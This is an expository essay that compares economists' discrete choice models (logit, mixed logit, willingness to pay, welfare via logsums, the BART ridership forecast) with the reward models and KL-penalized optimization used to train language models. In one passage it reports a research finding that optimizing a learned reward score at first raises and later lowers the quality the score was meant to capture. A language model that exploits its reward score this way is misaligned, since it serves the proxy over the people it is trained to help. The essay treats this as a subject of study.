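# Predicting welfare with choice models and optimizing against learned rewards

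## The same model of choice, put to two uses

A taste model is a statistical model used to infer from people's choices how they weigh the attributes of the alternatives. Economists have fitted such models since the 1970s, some to records of what people did (which route they drove, which car they bought) and some to surveys in which people choose among hypothetical products. They use the fitted models to predict demand for a short list of realistic alternatives and to compare the effects of policies on welfare. They also estimate willingness to pay, the payment that would leave a person exactly as well off with an improvement as without it.

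Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit nearly the same model to a different kind of choice. They show a person two responses to one question, record which one the person prefers, and use many such comparisons to estimate a function that scores any response. They call this function a reward model, and they train the language model to produce the responses that score highest. Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that "reward" is the reinforcement learning term for what choice modelers call utility.

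The ideas behind the model predate both uses. The psychologist Thurstone studied food preferences in the 1920s, and Luce published a probabilistic theory of choice in 1959. Economists adopted the version that Daniel McFadden, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2000, set out in a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. McFadden wanted a hard test of the model. He recalled in Access Magazine that he set out to forecast ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit, San Francisco's new electric rail system, while it was still being built.

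### Random utility and the logit formula

When a commuter can drive, take a bus or take a train, random utility theory gives each alternative i a utility Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ and assumes that the commuter chooses the alternative with the highest utility. The systematic part, Vᵢ, depends on things the analyst has measured. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum, such as V = a × minutes + b × fare, where a and b are both negative. These weights represent the tastes the analyst wants to estimate. The random part, εᵢ, covers everything else, such as a bad knee, a dislike of crowds or a colleague who offers lifts. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's work, he treated the commuter's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, whereas the psychologists before him had treated choice itself as random. The algebra is the same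 under both interpretations.

An analyst who knows V but not ε can only give each alternative a probability, and that probability depends on how ε varies. If the random parts are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of choosing alternative i has a simple form:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

This is the logit model. The sum runs over all available alternatives, and μ is larger when the random parts vary less. As μ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the alternative with the highest V approaches 1.

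Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* obtains this result from two properties of the Gumbel distribution. First, the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same μ is also a Gumbel variable. The analyst can therefore replace all the alternatives to i with one composite alternative, whose systematic utility is (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μVⱼ), summed over those alternatives. Second, the difference between two such variables follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is 1 / (1 + exp(−μz)). Substituting the difference between Vᵢ and the composite's systematic utility for z gives the logit formula. When the sum includes every alternative, the composite utility is called the logsum. It equals the expected utility of the best available alternative up to a constant, and under some conditions economists use it to get from choice probabilities to welfare.

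With two alternatives and μ equal to 1, the formula shrinks to

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂)))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Developers fit it to annotators' judgments with a reward r(x, y) in place of V, where x is the user's prompt and y is the response. A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 percent. The Gumbel assumption is a modeling choice, as it is in economics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives Bradley–Terry from that assumption and notes that Gaussian noise would have given the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead. Bradley–Terry also implies that preferences are transitive, at least as a strong tendency, and that they depend only on the difference in reward.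 According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both conditions.

Developers can infer differences in reward from comparisons, but not its level. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So if one response scores 7 on one prompt and another scores 3 on a different prompt, a developer can't tell from the scores which is better for its user. With μ fixed at 1, reward is also measured in units of annotator noise. Economists using logit models get a measure in money by dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price, which gives willingness to pay. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also gets its estimates from logit coefficients, though the choices are made by a language model. A reward model ordinarily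 has no price term to divide by.

Plain logit gives everyone with the same observed characteristics the same weights. It also fixes the odds between two alternatives regardless of what else is available. A new bus line nearly identical to the old one would therefore, implausibly, draw the same proportion of riders from the car as from the old bus. Mixed logit relaxes both restrictions. It lets the weights vary from person to person according to a distribution that the analyst estimates, and it predicts an alternative's share by averaging logit probabilities over that distribution. A latent class model instead uses a few groups, each with its own weights. For example, 60 percent of commuters might care mostly about time and 40 percent mostly about the fare, and the analyst estimates those shares along with the weights. McFadden and Train showed, as the Nobel Prize paper reports, that a mixed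 logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. Reward models mostly don't allow for differences between people. Koyejo observes that most machine-learning applications pool everybody's answers into one model, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that when annotators disagree, the pooled score reflects some rule for combining their opinions and shouldn't be treated as a neutral "human preference".

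### Attributes and raw text

An economist designing a choice survey defines the possible alternatives in advance. Suppose a study of bus services varies three attributes (fare, travel time and frequency), each with four levels. The study's design space, the set of all alternatives these levels can form, then contains 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 services. These form 2,016 different pairs, so a survey can ask respondents about a fair fraction of them; *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* used 240 two-alternative tasks. If utility is a sum of separate contributions from the three attributes, the analyst has at most nine weights to estimate, one for each level beyond each attribute's baseline.

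A reward model takes in raw text. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a response of 200 tokens (a longish paragraph) is one of 50,000²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. Nearly all are gibberish that no language model would write, but the rest are still far too many for annotators to sample the way a survey samples 64 bus services. Truong's *Human Preference Models* lists a finite set of explicit alternatives among the key assumptions of discrete choice models. Responses of limited length form a finite set, but it is too large to list explicitly.

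Nobody lists the attributes that matter, either. Developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text. Liu and colleagues count 12,288 such features in a network like GPT-3. If the features stayed fixed, fitting the reward model would be a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, the same calculation an economist runs on differences in fare and travel time. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, including the features. The economist can check whether the fitted weights on minutes and money look reasonable, while the developer gets a score that fits the comparisons but no list of the reasons behind it.

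### From comparisons to a trained policy

In this literature, a policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of response y given prompt x is written π(y|x). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy in three steps.

Developers take a network trained to predict the next token in a large body of text and train it further on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers). The result is the reference policy, π₀.

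Next they collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. To fit the reward model, they find the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, the same maximum-likelihood method that economists apply to commuters' choices.

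In the last step, the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization) updates the policy to make the responses that scored well more likely.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and says it handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons in a single step, but Rawat shows that this method follows from the same objective by a change of variables.

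That objective usually contains more than the score. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one almost never did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The number τ sets the price of movement, and Truong derives the policy that solves the problem exactly:

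π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A made-up case gives a feel for the strength of the pull. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model gives it two points more than every other response. With τ = 1, the optimized policy produces it about 7 times in 1,000. With τ = 0.25 it produces it about three times in four, and the policy has moved 4.6 nats.

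This is again a logit formula. If the reference policy were uniform, it would be McFadden's equation with r in place of V and 1/τ in place of μ. Weakening the penalty would then concentrate probability on the top-scoring alternative, as a smaller random part did for the commuter. The logsum also reappears, because the maximum value of the penalized objective for a given prompt is τ ln Z(x). Economists use the formula to describe how people choose from a menu, whereas in RLHF it determines what the language model will write.

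Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the reference policy, score each one with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. This grows roughly with the logarithm of n, from 0.6 nats for n = 4 to about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

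### Evaluating a function and searching it

Write r̂ for the fitted function, whether it scores bus services or paragraphs. An economist who predicts with it names some alternatives a₁, …, aₖ without consulting r̂: the present bus service, a faster one, a cheaper one. She evaluates r̂ at those k points and reports choice probabilities, a difference in logsums or a willingness to pay. A developer who optimizes with it looks instead for

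π̂ = the policy π that maximizes E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and puts π̂ into service. Nobody names the alternatives. In principle the search extends to every response that π₀ gives any probability, and the responses that users end up reading depend on r̂, errors included. In the bus study the errors in r̂ had no influence on which services the economist looked at.

Economists and AI developers can each put a choice model to either use. An economist may search a demand model for the most profitable fare, and a developer may use a reward model only to compare two finished systems. Still, Rawat describes two research cultures that roughly match the two uses. Econometricians put most of their effort into recovering preferences from data and get the best policy as a by-product. Control engineers typically take the objective as given and work on computing the policy that maximizes it. In RLHF,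 developers estimate the objective as econometricians do, then optimize against the estimate as control engineers do, as though it were the given objective.

The two uses also have different standards of success. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as a dynamic discrete choice model, an econometric model of people who make repeated choices and consider future consequences. They say that most econometric work on such models studies how estimated utility converges to true utility as the sample grows. They instead measure how much less value a learned policy achieves than the best possible policy.

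None of this makes the borrowed formula wrong, but using it doesn't establish that the theory behind it applies. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, already remarked that analysts could use or misuse logit without reference to the theory of choice behind it. Rawat makes the corresponding point about language models: optimizing a learned preference score is welfare analysis only if the score has a structural interpretation, meaning that it represents something in a model of what people value. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a learned score at first raised and later lowered the quality it was meant to represent. Econometricians have worked out in some detail when a fitted taste model can be trusted on alternatives specified in advance. It is a further question whether those results still hold when the fitted model selects the alternatives.

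## What choice econometrics guarantees

Econometricians have proved some results about the weights in a fitted logit model and others about the willingness to pay and welfare changes that economists compute from those weights. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and an ordinary transport study comes close enough to meeting most of these conditions that its author may never think about them.

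### What choices determine about utility

Like a reward model's scores, utilities have no fixed level, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no choice. Multiplying them all, including their random parts, by the same positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. Choices therefore determine only differences in utility, up to a positive scale factor. In the logit formula, each weight is multiplied by μ, and the analyst can estimate only the product.

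Suppose two groups of commuters have identical tastes, −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, but the second group's circumstances vary more, so that μ is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The estimates will then be −0.1 and −0.5 for the first group, and −0.05 and −0.25 for the second. The ratio of the two estimates is the same in both groups, and it implies that a minute is worth 20 cents. But someone who compared the time estimates directly could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second group cares half as much about time.

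Anything that is the same for all alternatives also drops out. A commuter has the same income whether she drives or takes the train, so income can affect her choice only if it matters more for one alternative than another. The statistics package Stata therefore estimates one fewer intercept than there are alternatives, and likewise one fewer coefficient than there are alternatives for each personal characteristic.

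The measured attributes must also vary separately. If every faster bus costs proportionately more, no amount of data can separate the weight on time from the weight on fare. Designers of choice surveys can prevent this by choosing which combinations of time and fare people see, but analysts working from records of actual trips are limited to the combinations the transport system offered.

### What large samples deliver

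If the model is correct, and the data can tell its parameters apart, the maximum-likelihood estimate β̂ converges to the true weights β as the number of independent choices N grows. Its error is also approximately normal in large samples:

√N (β̂ − β) → Normal(0, I⁻¹)

Here I is the information that an average choice carries about the weights. Suppose 1,000 commuters each choose between two services that differ only by a dollar in fare, and the true fare weight is −0.5. About 38 percent choose the more expensive service for other reasons, and the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.065. With 4,000 commuters, the standard error is half as large.

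That result depends on the model being correct. If no value of β reproduces the true choice probabilities, the estimate still converges, but to the value that brings the model closest to them in KL divergence, averaged over the choice sets in the study. A different mixture of choice sets would generally give a different value.

Mixed logit adds a computational problem, because software usually has to approximate the average over tastes by drawing tastes at random. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) report that simulated maximum likelihood has the same large-sample properties as the exact method if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the sample size, but warn that moderate samples are likely to need considerably more draws. They illustrate with a survey in which 4,654 respondents chose among six vehicles. The standard error on driving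 range was 0.069 with 250 draws per observation and 0.102 with 50. Under a more conventional formula, it fell from 0.058 to 0.051, even though using fewer draws makes the simulation less accurate.

### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay has an exact definition that doesn't depend on logit. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, start from indirect utility v(p, q, y), the highest utility a person can reach at prices p and income y when the quality of some good is q. The willingness to pay for an improvement from q₀ to q₁ is the amount w that solves

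v(p, q₁, y − w) = v(p, q₀, y)

Choice models commonly make utility linear in money. A dollar of cost then lowers utility by as much as a dollar of lost income, so the marginal utility of income, α, is minus the coefficient on cost. Write βₖ for the coefficient on attribute k and γ for the coefficient on cost. The equation then has a simple solution for a one-unit improvement:

w = −βₖ / γ

The scale μ multiplies both coefficients and cancels. The ratio is an estimate divided by an estimate, though, so its standard error has to reflect the uncertainty in both. The delta method obtains it by treating the ratio as a straight line near the estimated values:

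se(w) ≈ (1/|γ|) · √[Var(βₖ) + 2w·Cov(βₖ, γ) + w²·Var(γ)]

For the vehicle survey, McFadden and Train report a coefficient of 0.517 on each additional 100 miles of range and −0.264 on price, where price is in thousands of dollars divided by the logarithm of household income in thousands. These estimates imply that a household earning $50,000 would pay about $7,700 for 100 more miles of range. If the errors in the two coefficients are uncorrelated, the standard error is about $1,700. The 95 percent interval is then roughly $4,400 to $10,900, which is wide for a survey of more than 4,000 people. The delta method also becomes unreliable when the cost coefficient is small compared with its own standard error, because the true value of the denominator could then be near zero.

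### From choice probabilities to consumer surplus

The ratio βₖ/α values an improvement for someone who is certain to use the improved alternative. Many policies affect people who might use it, or who might switch to it. For them economists use the logsum. Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, extended the tools of applied welfare economics to such choices, and for logit the change in consumer surplus per person is

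ΔCS = (1/α) · [ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ¹) − ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ⁰)]

where 0 and 1 mark the situations before and after the change, and the utilities are on the estimated scale, with μ set to 1. The unknown constant in the logsum is the same in both situations and cancels. Dividing by α converts utility into dollars.

The logsum formula agrees with the textbook idea of surplus as the area under a demand curve. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, build a general framework on the fact that, in many choice models, the derivative of expected maximum utility with respect to one alternative's utility is the probability of choosing that alternative. The average gain per person from a small improvement in the bus is therefore its money value to a bus user multiplied by the share of people who use the bus. Adding up these small gains gives the logsum formula.

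Suppose a bus and a train both have utility 0, so that each gets half the commuters, and α is 0.5 per dollar. Making the bus five minutes faster raises its utility by 0.5, which is worth $1 to anyone who is sure to take it. The logsum rises from ln 2 to ln(1 + e^0.5), so the surplus per commuter rises by 56 cents. This is $1 times the bus's average share, which is 56 percent as its utility rises from 0 to 0.5 and its share from 50 to 62 percent.

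Now leave the bus alone and add a third alternative, also of utility 0. The shares fall to a third each, and the gain per commuter is

(ln 3 − ln 2) / 0.5 ≈ $0.81

All three alternatives have the same measured utility, so this comes entirely from the random parts of their utilities. A commuter with three alternatives has three chances to find one that suits her for reasons the analyst didn't measure, and she takes the best.

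### Why equal copies keep adding welfare

That reasoning is sensible if the third alternative is a ferry. But if it is a second bus, identical to the first and running at the same time, a commuter likes it exactly as much as the first, so adding it is worth nothing to her. Logit still gives 81 cents. With J equal alternatives, the logsum is ln J plus a constant, so each doubling of J adds another $1.39, and the total grows without limit.

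A nested logit lets the analyst group similar alternatives and allow their random parts to be correlated. The table compares the two models when every alternative after the train is a copy of the same bus. In the nested logit, the correlation among the buses' random parts is 0.96.

| Number of alternatives | Gain over two alternatives, plain logit | Gain, nested logit | True gain from exact copies |
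|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.81 | $0.14 | $0 |
| 10 | $3.22 | $0.49 | $0 |
| 100 | $7.82 | $1.12 | $0 |
| 1,000,000 | $26.24 | $4.26 | $0 |

Nesting slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Unless the correlation is perfect, each copy adds a little new randomness, and the largest of a set of Gumbel draws grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

In *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models* (working paper, 2002; revised version in the RAND Journal of Economics, 2005), Ackerberg and Rysman conclude that standard models tend to overpredict the gains from new products, which matters for price indices, among other things. They trace this to how the models treat unobserved characteristics. Each added product brings its own dimension, so products don't get closer together as their number grows. In a logit model, the expected difference between the random parts of two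 products is the same whether the market has five products or five hundred. When firms are spread out along a line of length 1, by contrast, the expected distance between a random pair falls from 1 with two firms to 1/2 with five. The criticism extends to nested logit and to models with random coefficients, although rich measured attributes reduce the role of the random part.

The number of products is somewhat arbitrary. Ackerberg and Rysman point out that a researcher can treat the BMW 3 Series as one car, list the 325 and the 330 separately, or also separate the 330i from the convertible. Under plain logit, splitting one car into three entries with the same measured utility raises predicted welfare, even though buyers gain nothing.

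They propose two repairs. One adds to utility a term that depends on the number of products, which could represent products crowding each other off the shelves of a limited number of shops. If that term were −δ ln J, then J equal products would have a logsum of (1 − δ) ln J, and δ = 1 would remove the gain from copies. The other shrinks the variance of the random part of utility as the number of products grows. Both let the analyst estimate the value of variety from markets with different numbers of products. The objection to standard logit is that it fixes the rate of gain by assumption. The true gain isn't always zero, because new products often have real value that nobody measured.

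The artefact hardly matters when a planner compares two bus timetables with the same number of services. But a planner who used the fitted logsum to decide how many services to run, while ignoring their cost, would keep adding services indefinitely.

### How flexible mixed logit is

Economists often defend mixed logit by pointing to the approximation result that McFadden and Train proved. Let P* be the choice probabilities from some random utility model, and choose any margin of error η, however small. Under conditions set out below, there is a mixed logit with probabilities P such that

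|P(i | C, s) − P\*(i | C, s)| ≤ η

for every choice set C, every alternative i in it and every vector s of a person's observed characteristics.

The conditions restrict the people, the alternatives they face and their preferences. Observed attributes and personal characteristics must lie in closed and bounded sets. The number of alternatives in a choice set must have an upper limit, and no two alternatives in a set can be arbitrarily close to identical in their observed attributes. Utility must be bounded and continuous, so that similar people have similar preferences over similar alternatives. Exact ties must have probability zero. McFadden and Train also take it as basic to preference theory that people have their tastes before they see the alternatives, so the distribution of tastes can't depend on which alternatives are offered.

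The proof is constructive. McFadden and Train approximate the true utility function by a polynomial in the observed and unobserved variables. The terms that involve only observed variables become the attributes of the mixed logit, and the unobserved variables become its random weights. Adding a small independent Gumbel term to each utility then turns the model into an average of logits. Because ties have probability zero, a small enough Gumbel term rarely changes anyone's choice.

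The theorem establishes that a good approximation exists. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it gives no practical indication of how many terms the polynomial needs or which distribution of tastes to try. The data may also fail to identify the parameters of the approximating model, and the theorem does not give a sample size at which an estimated mixed logit will be within η of the truth. However, McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which fairly simple mixtures, including latent class models with few classes, captured quite complex differences in taste.

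But their own simulations show that such differences can be hard to detect. In one, half the population put a weight of 1.5 on an attribute and the other half put −0.5 on it. With 1,000 simulated choices among three alternatives, a test for variation in tastes at the 5 percent level detected it in only 8.2 percent of repetitions. The plain logit estimates were close to the average weights, and the disagreement was hard to tell from ordinary noise. In a second simulation, half the population cared only about one attribute and half only about another, and the test detected the variation 39.8 percent of the time. So a pooled model can pass a reasonable check even when half the people dislike something it scores as good.

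*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) considers a different case, in which the list of alternatives is fixed and finite and the analyst wants correct predictions for every subset of it. Its main theorem shows that affine independence of the attribute vectors is necessary and sufficient for this. Affine independence means that no vector is a weighted average of the others, even if weights can be negative. With n alternatives, it requires at least n − 1 attributes. In the paper's example, four DVD products have two attributes, one fewer than required. For 12 of the 24 possible preference rankings, no mixed logit that is linear in those two attributes gives a good approximation.

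The paper illustrates the commercial consequences with a retailer who has to drop product 1 or product 2. Buyers of product 1 would actually switch to the high-margin product 3, while buyers of product 2 would leave without buying. The linear model can't represent much switching from product 1 to product 3, so a retailer who relies on it may drop product 2 and lose a quarter of the customers. Adding squares and interactions of the attributes can satisfy the condition, so the result is consistent with McFadden and Train, who allow as many polynomial terms as necessary.

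The survey of 64 bus services falls much further short. Its model, in which each attribute contributes separately, has nine variables, and the condition requires 63. An analyst could reach 63 by including every interaction among the levels, but each service beyond the baseline would then in effect have its own free weight. The model could match any pattern of substitution, but choices about one service would no longer help her predict demand for another. Economists accept a less flexible model so that they can make such predictions.

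### Five conditions

An economist can trust an estimated willingness to pay or change in surplus, within its standard error, when five conditions hold. Trusting a predicted choice probability in the same way requires only the first three.

1. **The analyst fixes the alternatives independently of the estimation error.** A standard error describes how the estimate for a given alternative would vary from one sample to another. The interval for 100 more miles of range assumes that the economist would have asked about those miles whatever the survey had shown. If she reports an alternative because its estimate came out highest, the interval no longer has its stated coverage.

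2. **The alternatives lie in the range that the study covered.** Maximum likelihood fits the model to the choice sets in the data, and McFadden and Train's approximation holds on a bounded set of attributes. A forecast for a bus twice as fast as any in the survey relies on the assumed shape of the utility function as well as on the data.

3. **The analyst has listed the attributes that matter.** Logit treats everything else as independent noise. If the faster buses are also cleaner and the analyst recorded only speed, the estimated weight on speed will include some of the value of cleanliness. Predictions stay accurate while the two go together, and they fail for a fast, dirty bus.

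4. **The analyst knows the marginal utility of income, and it is stable.** Willingness to pay and the logsum formula both divide by it. With α at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the third alternative in the example would be worth $1.62. The simple formula also requires α to stay the same before and after the change, which is reasonable for a bus fare and doubtful for a house or a university degree. Even careful work makes compromises here. The vehicle study let α vary with income through a price variable that, as McFadden and Train acknowledge, violates a condition of consumer theory.

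5. **Choices reveal what matters to welfare.** A survey respondent needs a reason to answer truthfully. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, treat it as necessary, though not sufficient, that respondents see some chance of their answers affecting the decision and of having to pay if it goes ahead. They recount a 1979 experiment with goose-hunting permits in which hunters' stated willingness to sell exceeded what they accepted in cash by about 60 percent. Economists still dispute how far such gaps undermine survey values in general. Actual purchases avoid the problem of hypothetical payment, but they reveal welfare only as far as the buyers understood what they were buying.

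## Predicting inside and outside the alternatives that were studied

Suppose that in the survey of 64 bus services the fares ran from $1 to $4, the travel times from 20 to 50 minutes, and the frequencies from a bus every 5 minutes to one every 20. An economist who has fitted a logit to the answers can enter any values for these attributes. She is interpolating if she enters a 35-minute bus at $2.50, because each attribute lies between levels that respondents saw, but extrapolating along a studied attribute if she enters a 10-minute bus. Predicting choices about a tram is harder, because commuters may care about its smoother ride or fixed stops, and no respondent chose between services that differed in those respects. She would be extrapolating to an attribute never observed.

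A model can interpolate to a service that no one has seen. Surveys commonly show only a fraction of the possible combinations of fare, time and frequency, and the model fills in the rest by assuming that the contributions of these attributes add up. Records of actual trips need more care, because where fast buses have always been expensive, a fast, cheap bus is far from anything commuters have been offered, even though its speed and fare are each within the observed range.

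### What the standard error covers

A smaller example shows how uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Let 1,000 commuters each choose between a car and a bus. The bus takes 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes, with 250 commuters facing each time, and nothing else varies. The utility of a bus that takes x minutes, relative to the car, is

V(x) = a + b·x

with true values a = 1.75 and b = −0.05, so that half the commuters would take a 35-minute bus. In large samples the variance of the estimated utility is

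Var[V̂(x)] = Var[V̂(x̄)] + (x − x̄)² · Var(b̂)

where x̄ is the middle of the data, here 35 minutes. (In general it is an average that gives more weight to choices whose outcome was hard to predict.) The fitted line pivots around this middle point. An error in the slope hardly matters close to the pivot, and it matters more in proportion to the distance from it.

| Bus travel time | Standard error of utility | Predicted share taking the bus | Standard error of share |
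|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 0.066 | 50% | 1.6 points |
| 20 minutes | 0.112 | 68% | 2.4 points |
| 10 minutes | 0.164 | 78% | 2.8 points |
| 100 minutes | 0.397 | 4% | 1.4 points |

The 100-minute bus lies furthest from the data, and the standard error of its utility is six times that at the center. But its predicted share has the smallest standard error in the table, because the logit curve is nearly flat when a share is close to zero. Someone who looked only at the shares could therefore mistake this extrapolation for the most precise prediction.

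When services have several attributes, the variance of the estimated utility difference between two of them is d′Σd, where d lists their differences in fare, time and frequency and Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. Doubling every difference quadruples the variance. The variance is also large when d points in a direction in which the data barely varied, as it does for the fast, cheap bus.

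All of this assumes that utility is linear in travel time. Suppose instead that commuters don't care about shortening a trip to less than 20 minutes, because 20 minutes already feels short. The true share for the 10-minute bus is then 68 percent, the same as for the 20-minute one. The model predicts 78 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 72 to 83. With 100,000 commuters instead of 1,000, the interval would narrow to 77 to 78 percent, and the economist would be more confident in a wrong prediction.

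Write V\* for the line to which the estimates converge as the sample grows. The error in a prediction then has two parts:

V̂(x) − V(x) = [V̂(x) − V\*(x)] + [V\*(x) − V(x)]

The first bracket shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and the variance formula describes only that bracket. The second bracket is the error in the assumed shape, and it stays the same size however many people answer. In the example, the straight line and the true curve agree at all four travel times in the data, so no number of further choices at those times could reveal the mistake. An economist who distrusted the line could give each travel time its own weight, but then she would have no prediction for 10 minutes, because that prediction depended on assuming a straight line.

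The variance formula is even less help for the tram. The data contain no information about the weight on an attribute that never varied, so the analyst typically omits the attribute or copies a weight from a similar alternative. Either way, she fixes the weight instead of estimating it, so it adds nothing to the standard error. Her interval for the tram can be exactly as narrow as the one for a bus with the same fare, time and frequency.

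### The BART forecast

McFadden chose the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) as the hard test of his model. It presented the tram problem on the scale of a metropolitan region. BART's builders officially forecast that it would carry about 15 percent of all work trips. McFadden (2002) writes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that this figure was based loosely on a gravity model, with some boosterism added. A gravity model divides a region into zones and makes the flow of travelers between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. Planners could not easily use such a model to predict the effect of a new rail line.

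McFadden's team surveyed individual commuters in 1972, surveyed a larger sample in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. He reports that the team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, and that it carried 6.2 percent. He calls this "spot on" but says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much it mattered that people could reach BART by car or bus. They also predicted too much bus use.

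McFadden had already warned planners at a 1976 seminar that models of individual choice held "many uncharted pitfalls for the user". In the same talk, he said that a major advantage of these models was that they could address the demand for a new mode of transport. Brown (1978) collected the seminar's papers in *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods*.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes one of these pitfalls in detail. Train fitted a logit model with 22 coefficients to data on how 771 people travelled to work before BART service was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. He then applied the model to a sample of workers surveyed after BART opened, adding three alternatives: BART reached on foot, by bus and by car.

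He could calculate travel times and costs for the new alternatives, but not the effects of their unmeasured attributes. His logit had a constant for each alternative that stood for the average effect of everything he hadn't measured, so he borrowed constants from existing alternatives. He gave BART reached by car the constant for the bus reached by car. He gave BART reached on foot or by bus the constant for the bus reached on foot, which was zero because that alternative was the baseline.

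The table gives his predictions and the actual choices, in percent. The two columns on the right come from a later step, in which he removed the option of walking to BART.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted without BART on foot | Actual without BART on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.19 | 59.53 | 55.84 | 59.90 |
| Shared car | 20.95 | 21.57 | 22.89 | 21.71 |
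| Bus, on foot | 11.37 | 10.71 | 12.51 | 10.78 |
| Bus, by car | 2.20 | 1.42 | 2.41 | 1.43 |
| BART, on foot | 7.53 | 0.63 | – | – |
| BART, by bus | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| BART, by car | 3.94 | 5.20 | 5.29 | 5.23 |

The model's prediction implies that about 48 people in the sample would walk to BART, twelve times the four who did. That gap is too large to be due to chance. For the three BART alternatives combined, the model predicted a share of 12.3 percent, but the actual share was 6.8 percent. Its prediction for buses and BART together was 37 percent too high.

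### Three possible causes

Train suspected the fixed odds of plain logit, which economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. This property lets an analyst add alternatives to a fitted logit and recompute the shares, so the forecast depended on it. But it would also lead the model to overstate how many people BART drew out of cars, as it would for a duplicate bus line.

To test this, he fitted two models without that restriction to the pre-BART sample. In both, a commuter chooses among driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then, if she picks public transport, decides which kind to use. The first model represented public transport by the option she was most likely to use, and the second combined all the options in a logsum. The first overpredicted public transport use by 35 percent and the second by 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for plain logit. Train concluded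 that fixed odds were not a primary cause, though they might have contributed somewhat. That may slightly understate their role, since the logsum version removed about two-fifths of the excess.

He next suspected that people might value the same attribute differently on BART than on the bus, which the old data couldn't reveal. A minute on a comfortable train might be less unpleasant than a minute on a bus, waiting indoors might be easier, and walking to a station might be worse because parking lots surround many of them. He fitted models to post-BART choices and found no significant difference in the weights on riding time, either kind of waiting, or walking. These tests can't have been very sensitive, because only about 43 people in the sample used BART.

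The other possibility was that walking to BART had attributes that no earlier alternative had, which would affect its constant. Train had borrowed a value of zero for this constant, but when he estimated it from post-BART choices, it was significantly below zero. He took this as evidence that unmeasured attributes had contributed to the error, although the constant doesn't identify which ones.

The error was large. If every worker had faced the average probabilities, a constant of about −2.6 would have been needed to bring the prediction down to the actual share. At the model's weight on walking, that is equivalent to 37 more minutes on foot per round trip. No standard error would have reflected this error, because Train had set the constant to zero by assumption.

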